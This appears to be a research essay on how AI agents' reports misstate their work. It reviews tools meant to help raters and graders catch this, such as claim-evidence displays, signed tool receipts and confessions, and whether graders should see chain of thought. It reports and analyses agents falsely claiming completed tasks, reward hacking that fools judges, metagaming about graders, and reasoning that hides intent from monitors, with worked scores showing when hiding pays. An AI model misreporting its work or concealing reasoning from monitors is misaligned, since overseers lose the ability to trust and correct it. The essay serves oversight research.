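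The judge in the BenchShield experiment would do worse than that. It cleared 65% of the reward hacking as legitimate but only 37.5% of the legitimate runs. If those rates held in general, a developer who rewarded every run the judge cleared would train the agent to cheat, and collecting more such verdicts would only reinforce the cheating. The sample is too small to establish that this judge generally clears cheating more often than legitimate work.

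Disagreement among annotators is less dangerous if it is random, because a developer can reduce its effect by averaging several annotators' helpfulness scores for the same attempt. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. The AgentBoundary figures don't show which kind of mistake its annotators made, because agreement measures only whether people give the same score, and five annotators who all overlook the same failed tool call could still agree perfectly.

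## Tests of interface, logging and reporting changes

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if every rater misses the same failed tool call. Researchers have therefore tried changing what raters see, who writes the log, and what the model has to report. They have tested most of these changes only as aids for a person or program reviewing finished work. Those used in training are hindsight feedback, the Proof-of-Use reward, mixtures of cheap and careful labels, and OpenAI's "confessions". A good review aid won't necessarily make a good training signal, because a model in training can adapt to the display's weaknesses.

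### One failed task in three views

This variation on the earlier flight request is illustrative, and its reading times and errors are estimates. The spreadsheet is now locked. The model tries to add the row, gets a "permission denied" error and never opens the sheet to check. In its final message, it still claims to have found a fare of €139, compared the available airlines and added a row to the spreadsheet. The 400-line log contains the two blocked airline sites, the unchecked exchange rate and, on line 371, the permission error.

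| What the rater sees | Amount of text | Reading time | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | 40 words | 10 seconds | Accepts all three statements, unless the rater can open the spreadsheet |
| Raw log | 4,000 words | 17 minutes in full, 3 minutes if skimmed | A skimming rater sees the attempt to add the row and misses the error. The exchange rate is easy to miss either way |
| Each claim beside its evidence | 150 words | 1 to 2 minutes | Finds the failed write and probably the blocked sites, but misses the exchange rate |

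The times assume 240 words a minute, plus some time to open the evidence in the last case.

The claim-by-claim display works here only if it selects the right evidence. If it shows the model's request to add the row but leaves out the result, the rater will probably accept the claim. The display would also omit the exchange rate, because the final message never mentions it. A separate list of failed tool calls would make the locked spreadsheet hard to miss, but it would omit the exchange rate too, since that code ran without an error.

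### Evidence beside each claim

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes claims about actions from claims about outcomes. An action claim such as "I added the row" can link to the tool call that did it, but an outcome claim such as "The fare is in the spreadsheet" needs a link to a later step that checked it. The paper's hand-coded cases often lacked such a step. The paper suggests that interfaces should mark outcome claims that no later step verified, and show the report alongside the agent's plan and log.

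Yang and colleagues, who studied coding agents' reports in SWE-chat, propose that agents supply evidence in their reports. An agent would identify the version its report covers, the conditions of any test, the record that supports each claim, and what remains unchecked. The agent whose plugin passed a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in application would report that result and add that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real application. The researchers haven't tested how such reports affect readers' decisions.

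The researchers tested FaithDetector, a program that reads a report and the log that precedes it, picks out the claims that can be checked, and returns a verdict on each with the relevant excerpt. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Since both methods had the same logs, the improvement came from how FaithDetector checked the claims. The researchers caution that their labels might share some of the detector's errors.

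People have gained less from such displays. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. In the first, participants used its ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained two.

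The second study compared ways to summarize the log. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements. The displays were tested on different tasks, so this comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

The researchers built their final display around the list of requirements. It marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and lists the assumptions the agent made. Clicking an item opens the relevant screenshot and log passage. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

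| Measure | Ordinary display | Requirements linked to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two verdicts out of 48. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is more worrying, and the researchers suspect the green check marks contributed to it. They had written the annotations by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display did too. Linking claims to evidence saves readers time, but it can't correct a false account if the links and marks come from that account. Marks based on tool results might be more reliable.

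### Reopening the pages an agent used

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a viewer that lets a reviewer retrace the work of an agent that browses the web. A language model reads the request, the answer and the log, and selects the pages the answer relied on. The viewer then opens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. In one example, the agent looked for cheap student apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can see the wrong location in the search box and correct it there without losing the student filter or the price sorting.

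Two of the researchers labelled every step of 96 trajectories to find out how much of a log a reviewer would need to trace or verify the answer. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps, or 25%, were needed. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The labelling took about 20 hours, or 12 to 13 minutes per trajectory, though these trajectories averaged only 12 steps.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and submitted what they thought was the correct answer. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat interface with source links. Both interfaces included the full list of steps, so the study compares ways of presenting a record rather than full and partial records. When participants got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary interface. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the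 right answer in 19 of 28 trials (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

Both HANSEL and the list of requirements saved time and raised confidence but did not clearly improve accuracy. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. If the results hold, paid annotators using such tools would produce more ratings per hour with nearly the same share of mistakes. Ordinary users might check less than these participants did, since a researcher was watching the participants and had asked them for correct answers.

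HANSEL's selection of pages can also introduce errors. It found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. About one in six of its highlights was invalid, sometimes because the language model had mistaken its own reasoning for text on the page. It is also instructed to drop abandoned searches and pages that block the agent. This keeps the display short, but in the flight example it would remove the two blocked sites, which are the evidence against the claim "I compared the available airlines". Live pages can change too, so a fare might differ by the time the reviewer opens the page.

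A checklist directs raters' attention without hiding anything from them. *UserToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to infer a user's preferences, uses a three-panel interface that shows human verifiers the messages, including those from tools, and the descriptions of the available tools. Their checklist includes whether the agent's response agrees with what the tools returned and whether it reveals sensitive information unnecessarily. Verifiers mark each example as pass, fail or skip, and these marks determine which examples enter the benchmark. A skip option could be useful in training too, because a rater who can't tell what happened wouldn't have to guess.

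### Records the agent cannot write

Something other than the agent has to record tool calls and their results. Otherwise, no display can show raters an error message that the agent discarded, or reveal from the agent's words alone that a tool call never happened.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, writes a receipt for each call. Suppose a user asks how many emails Alice has sent. The model requests a search, and the runtime performs it and records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the sender. The runtime adds hashes of the input and output, short codes that change if the text changes, and signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives. The model then labels the basis of each claim in its answer and cites a receipt for it.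 If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt records three, the checking program flags the claim.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial responses, 1,200 of them with planted errors. The system caught 94% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91% of false claims that a search found nothing, and 88% of wrong counts. It did worse on inferences presented as facts (82%) and invented sources (78%). It also flagged 4% of the error-free responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

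Even a 4% false-alarm rate would be a burden in ordinary use. If Basu's overall rates applied to GPT-5.4's traffic, and OpenAI's graders correctly found 207 false claims about tools per 100,000 replies, the system would raise about 190 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to open about 22 alarms to find one real case.

The receipts have other weak points. The models labeled their claims as instructed only 85% to 92% of the time, and a dishonest model could label an inference as a tool result. A misleading paraphrase may not contradict any fact on the receipt. In the format Basu prints, the signature covers the hash of the output but not the number of results or the key facts, so a careful checker would recompute those from the stored output.

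A signature is also only as informative as the process that reported the result. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, has a separate signing program keep the log and hold the keys. The signing program labels results from the agent's own process differently from results sent by a separate program that ran the tool, so a reader can see which entries depend on the agent's own report. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the outside service sign the receipt. If an airline took part, an agent that had hallucinated a payment confirmation would have no receipt from the airline. But this works only for services that agree to issue receipts.

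Signatures can't show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing completeness against a second record that the agent doesn't write, and acknowledges that events outside the second record remain unverifiable.

Genuine records can also be attached to the wrong claim. For example, a report might cite a real test that was run on an earlier version of the program. To detect such mismatches, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, compute one hash from the exact words of a claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source, and all the steps up to the answer. Changing any of these breaks the match. They attempted 1,280 swaps between claims, sources, actions and runs, and their checker caught 1,275. When they stored the citations and the log separately, the checks caught only 18% of the swaps between claims, compared with 99%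 for the combined receipt. Writing and checking the receipts took about two milliseconds per run.

An intact receipt still doesn't show that a claim is true. In one test on 128 questions, the program copied the title of the top search result as its answer. Every receipt passed, although only 8% of the answers matched the correct answer by the researchers' rough measure. Hu and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the cited passage supports the claim. Their simplest check, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 claims they wrote to defeat it. A stricter check that also looks for conflicts wrongly accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test, and 9% when the errors were of new types.

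An accurate record of an agent's work may not be enough to make its report accurate. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) inserted the true activity log before the report. In episodes where the agent had asked for permission after acting, this lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%.

### Comparing files and accounts before and after

A program can save the state of a user's files and accounts before and after a task, then list what the agent created, changed or deleted. In the example with the locked spreadsheet, the list would be empty, so a rater could see in a few seconds that the final message was wrong.

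Ma and colleagues use such comparisons to score agents in MM-ToolSandBox, where human experts verified each of the 258 main tasks and its success criteria. A rater can judge a list of the actual changes against the request, without needing a list of the expected ones. This could help raters catch unrequested side effects, which LLM judges often failed to identify in recordings of desktop work. For example, a status update sent to the whole company would appear as a new message in a channel the user never mentioned. However, the benchmark doesn't measure whether people rate better when they see a list of the actual changes.

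The method can't show work that leaves no trace in the saved files, so checking claims about reading, searching and testing still requires a log. In a shared spreadsheet, colleagues' edits would appear alongside the agent's. The method also doesn't capture an email's effect on its recipient.

### Who may read the full record

A display with more evidence reveals more about the user. Basu's example receipt for an email search stores the sender's name and the subject line. A viewer that reopens pages may need the user's login, which a paid annotator shouldn't have.

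Encryption solves only part of this. In *Notarized Agents*, the service encrypts each receipt with a key that belongs to the agent's owner, who can use the receipts to reconstruct what the agent did. An annotator can't read them unless the owner shares their contents. Storing only hashes would reveal less, but then the annotator couldn't read the text at all, because a hash can confirm that a text hasn't changed but can't show what it said.

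Developers can also remove private details before anyone reads the log. According to Yang and colleagues, the creators of SWE-chat used one program to hide personal information and another to remove passwords and similar credentials. This may do little harm when a reader is checking whether a test passed, but a reader can't tell whether an agent emailed the right person if the addresses are hidden. Some logs never record the recipient at all. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that one set of guidance requires logs to include the action an agent requested but doesn't require details such as the recipient.

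### A few careful ratings among many cheap ones

Even if raters were allowed to read everything, comparing 10,000 pairs of trajectories would take them about 6,700 hours, based on the earlier estimate of 20 minutes per trajectory. If they read the full record for 5% of the pairs and spent three minutes on each of the others, the total would fall to about 810 hours.

Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose studied this kind of trade-off in 2024. They trained language models to classify text, using a limited budget for labels that were either cheap and unreliable or expensive and reliable. For some budgets, a mixture gave better accuracy for the money than either kind alone. The models did not use tools, so the result doesn't show how the method would work on agents that can influence what raters see.

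For agents, a lot depends on how the developer uses the careful ratings. Simply mixing them in with the others may accomplish little. In the extended CUDA example, an admission of failure earns −4 and a false claim of success earns 16t − 5, where t is the rater's trust in such claims. A rater who sees everything would give the false claim −5. If a share q of the ratings come from full views and the agent can't predict which, the average score for a false claim is

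−5 + 16t × (1 − q)

At a trust of one half, false claims score higher than admissions until q, the share of full-view ratings, exceeds 87.5%. When q is 5%, a false claim averages 2.6 points, far above the −4 for an admission. The developer could add a penalty whenever a full view exposes a lie, but with so few full-view ratings the penalty would have to exceed 132 points. Any mistake by the careful raters would then distort the scores badly.

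Careful ratings are more useful when used to train a reward model that reads whole trajectories. After learning from a few hundred fully reviewed runs that raters dislike false claims of success, the model could recognize such claims in the other runs. When training it on the less thorough ratings, the developer would need to give it only what each rater saw, as Lang and Forré propose. The approach depends on the careful reviews including enough hidden failures. The developer could find more of these by reviewing runs that a detector flags, but would still need to review some runs at random to find the kinds of failure the detector misses.

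A random sample can also measure how far ratings from the partial view can be trusted. Raters would score the same runs from both the partial and full views, and the average difference would estimate how much the partial view inflates scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 400 runs would give the average to within about 0.15 points. In the shopping study, customers' ratings of one chatbot fell by 1.1 points out of 5 after they learned about their purchases, so a sample of this size would have been more than large enough to detect the problem. A developer could then stop training or change the reward, even without knowing which of the other ratings were wrong.

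### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI proposed training models to report their own shortcuts in a second output, called a confession. Training rewards the ordinary answer as usual, and a grader then scores the confession only for honesty.

In the flight example, the final message would still be the first output. A good confession would add that two airline sites were blocked, that the exchange rate came from memory, and that the attempt to add a row to the spreadsheet failed. Confessions could therefore reveal what the final message omitted, which claim-by-claim displays do not. The model has the relevant tool results in its input, so it may be able to report them without anyone having to search the log. However, confessions require an extra output and an extra round of grading, and anyone who reads them has more text to get through.

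The separate reward is meant to let a model keep whatever credit its answer earned and earn more by admitting a shortcut. If a single score covered both the answer and the admission, admitting the shortcut could earn credit for honesty but lose credit for the task. Because separate scoring leaves the answer's score unchanged, a confession doesn't by itself discourage shortcuts. If the developer starts lowering that score whenever the model confesses, the model again has an incentive to hide them.

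The main objection is that the confession's grader may have a limited view too. Suppose the model has taken a shortcut. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission as honest, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, training favours admission only when

a > d

A grader that reads the "permission denied" error will accept the admission and reject the denial. If the log contains no sign of the failure, as when the agent in the CUDA example discards its error messages, the grader has little reason to reject a denial. It may even reject the true admission, because nothing in the log supports it. Training on these grades would then teach the model to admit failures that the grader can find and to deny the others.

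A grader could avoid this by accepting every admission, but that would give the model a reason to accuse itself falsely. It could earn full marks by confessing to every possible fault on every task, and readers would have another long text to sort through. To discourage that, the grader has to reject some admissions, and with a limited view it will sometimes reject true ones.

If a model learned a general habit of honesty from the shortcuts the grader can see, it might also be honest about the ones the grader can't see. The graded examples can't show whether it would be, just as they couldn't settle the questions about hidden installations.

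In a related proposal for coding agents, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a report's faithfulness separately from the task's success. An evaluator would be given three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges so much that it discards real progress. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should score well as a report. They haven't tested this in training, and they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to imitate an agent's environment, which learned to insert assurances of success into the tool results it predicted. Its scores from LLM judges rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate.

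Researchers could test the objection to confessions directly by setting tasks in which they know about every shortcut but the confession's grader can see only half of them. If training made models more likely to confess to the visible shortcuts but not to the hidden ones, the grader's limited view would be the likely cause.

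## Why some graders are kept from reading the chain of thought

Most of these remedies give raters more to look at, but some developers withhold the chain of thought from the LLM graders they use in training. They expect that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks will learn to write reasoning that looks good, and that the reasoning will then stop being useful as evidence.

### What grading does to the reasoning

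Training gives a model an incentive to keep unwelcome facts out of its final message. If nobody scores the chain of thought, the model has no direct incentive to keep them out of its reasoning. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning may reveal things that training rewards the model for leaving out of its output, such as an intent to misbehave. An automated monitor that reads the reasoning can then flag them.

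In the flight example, two airline sites would not load. The model can admit this or write that it compared "the available airlines". Suppose, with scores invented for illustration, that an LLM grader doesn't receive the tool results and gives the more confident message 1 point and the admission 0.7. If the grader also reads the reasoning, it gives the confident message 0 when the reasoning shows that the model decided to hide the failure.

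| What the model does | Grader reads only the message | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that two sites were blocked | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hides it, and the reasoning mentions the decision | 1 | 0 |
| Hides it, and the reasoning doesn't mention the decision | 1 | 1 |

When the grader reads only the message, training favours hiding the gap, and a misleading message earns the same score whether or not the reasoning admits the shortcut. The developer gets a misleading model, but its reasoning may still reveal the shortcut. When the grader also reads the reasoning, an honest message scores higher than a misleading one whose reasoning admits the shortcut, so the model may become more honest for a while. However, a misleading message still scores highest if nothing in the reasoning reveals the shortcut.

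This changes if the model needs to write the decision down. A model works things out in its chain of thought, so it might do worse at a complicated deception if it couldn't plan it in writing. If leaving the plan out lowers the deceptive message's score by c points on average, the honest message scores higher when c is above 0.3. Leaving out a remark about two blocked sites probably barely lowers the score. Grading the reasoning should therefore work best against shortcuts that take a lot of written planning.

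### Why tool calls are different

The developer could instead give the grader the two failed page loads and tell it to reject messages that hide them. Both misleading versions would then score zero, whatever the reasoning contained, and the honest message would score highest.

Someone can check the effects of a tool call, such as whether a page loaded or a spreadsheet gained a row, without relying on what the model writes. The chain of thought changes nothing outside the model, so there is no file or account to compare it with. It may also leave out part of what led to the model's decision.

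Tool logs can also mislead. An agent can run a search for show and ignore the results, or discard an error message before it reaches the log. But the program that runs the tools can keep its own record of both actions, while no outside program can record why the model took them.

### The first experiments

In 2025, OpenAI reported using a monitor on a reasoning model during training. The model had to complete partly written software so that it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code. It alternated between writing reasoning and viewing or editing files. The monitor, another language model, read the reasoning, actions and final outputs, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. The model being trained discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments, and both appear as large spikes in the monitor's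 results. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did much worse. This is stronger evidence for the value of reading the reasoning than Sheahan and Carroll's finding that forecasts lost only some accuracy without it.

OpenAI's researchers also showed that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks well-intentioned can lead it to omit incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave, as in the last row of the table. It is less clear how much grading it takes to cause this.

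### What developers say they do, and what happened by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly when it trains reasoning models. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines for the safety evidence a company should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The outline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". OpenAI describes the guidelines as best practices that it expects to revise, so they don't establish that every run meets this standard.

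Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that graders had received the reasoning in some of them too. For Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, graders received the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The rule mattered less for Anthropic because its risk report relied little on the claim that people can monitor its models' reasoning.

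OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had done harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure.

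Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that the analysis removed 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised. The rest remains because the measurements are coarse. Two graders with slightly different prompts sometimes disagree even when neither sees the reasoning, so OpenAI could have missed a change in 1% of the scores. Redwood Research guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. In that case, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the trajectories would still cover 1.5 billion tokens.

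Redwood Research describes how such a small effect could matter. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), and the grader marks down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the general measure stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed something like this at about 3%. Even then, it expects the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The developer would mainly lose evidence of the model's inclinations.

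OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading affected various amounts of reasoning, nearly always more than in the released models. The properties it tracked, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change. Redwood Research replies that rare admissions of bad intent might be much more sensitive to training, and would like OpenAI to test this.

The incident also matters for OpenAI's traffic study, where graders used the chain of thought to identify false claims about tools. If accidental grading made GPT-5.4's chain of thought less revealing, those graders would have missed more false claims. Accidental grading therefore can't explain why the reported rate was three times that of GPT-5.2, but it could mean that the true rate was even higher.

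### Reasoning can change without a grader reading it

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't protect it completely. The same network writes the reasoning and the final message, so training that polishes one can affect the other. Redwood Research says that researchers have observed this effect, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that both effects matter more than the accidental grading of reasoning did, and warns against focusing too much on that mistake.

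Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a KL penalty may also cause a model's reasoning to stop matching its output. This penalty lowers the reward when a model's text becomes too unlike what it would have written before training. They told language models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. In two runs, one with the penalty and one without, only the model trained with the penalty ended up with reasoning that didn't match its output.

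A plausible explanation is that the penalty discouraged the model from writing about cheating, since the original model would rarely have done so. The penalty would then work like a grader that prefers ordinary-looking reasoning, even though no grader read the text. Two runs can't establish this, but they suggest that developers should check every part of the reward for pressure on the reasoning, including parts that don't come from a grader.

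Models can also come to reason more about graders during training. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied metagaming, their term for a model reasoning about how someone might score or monitor it, beyond what the task mentions. During a part of o3's training that came before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader metagaming also became more common, even on some tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

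One of their tests checks whether the model falsely claims to have completed an impossible programming task. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples late in this training and 58.3% in the released model. In another test, on falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started behaving well for good reasons, or it may still reason about graders without writing it down. The researchers were still working on a way to tell these apart. If OpenAI had graded the reasoning in these tests, a fall in metagaming would have been even harder to interpret, because training would have rewarded that fall.

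### The evidence is getting weaker

OpenAI also tests whether models can control their reasoning on request, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while they think. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning too. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor results as reassuring. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

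By September, OpenAI was reporting in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. (The 0.3% isn't directly comparable, because models do worse as their reasoning gets longer.) Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it about the monitoring. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

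In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (November 2026) reported that models that predict text better before further training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. They also reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March, however, The Decoder had reported that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, so the effect may depend on the model or the training. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

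This weakens the case for withholding the reasoning, because there will be less evidence to preserve. It also weakens the case for grading the reasoning, because if a model can take a shortcut without writing it down, the value of c in the flight example approaches zero and the grader has nothing to penalize.

### Reading the reasoning without scoring it

The argument for letting graders read the chain of thought is that they make mistakes without it. A grader might reward a correct-looking result even though the reasoning shows that the model made it up. Halstead and Westover suspect that o3 learned to make false claims about its work partly because its reward model could not see the reasoning. A developer who keeps the reasoning from graders may preserve it as good evidence of bad habits, but may also train the model into those habits.

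One compromise lets monitors read the reasoning but bases the reward only on actions and outputs. OpenAI does the first part on all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Simple detectors look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate the full transcript before alerting a person. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the system combines several kinds of evidence, this result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

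The developer's response to an alert matters a great deal. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 runs, and half of those shortcuts are visible in its reasoning. The developer throws out the 50 flagged runs and trains the model to imitate the other 950, which still contain 50 shortcuts. If the model copies that mixture, its shortcut rate falls from 10% to about 5.3%, but none of the remaining shortcuts are visible in its reasoning, so the next audit misses them all. Throwing out the flagged runs has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

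A safer response is to use the flagged runs to find out what the grader needs to see. If the reasoning reveals that the model hid two blocked sites, the developer can add failed page loads to the grader's input. The grader would then penalize the shortcut whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning. This works only when the shortcut leaves a trace in the actions or outputs, and there may be none if a model reports a guess from memory as something it worked out carefully.

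The audit also can't reveal shortcuts that the reasoning never mentions, or mistakes that the model doesn't recognize. Over time, even a careful developer may select for models that leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that when a company turns the misbehaviour it catches into new tests and improves its models until they pass, it may favour models that reason about what the monitor will catch. This can happen even if no grader reads the reasoning, as long as the company keeps the versions that raise fewer alarms.

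In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (December 2026), Bakker and Anwar proposed rewarding reasoning for being informative. Their reward measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the model's own output (the mutual information between them). It doesn't require a monitor's verdict or a label for good and bad behaviour, so the model gains nothing directly by sounding innocent. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

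However, reasoning that predicts the output can still misreport the work. If the model's reasoning states that it compared all the airlines, and its final message repeats this, the reasoning predicts the message perfectly. But both statements are false, and a grader would have to see the two failed page loads to know that.
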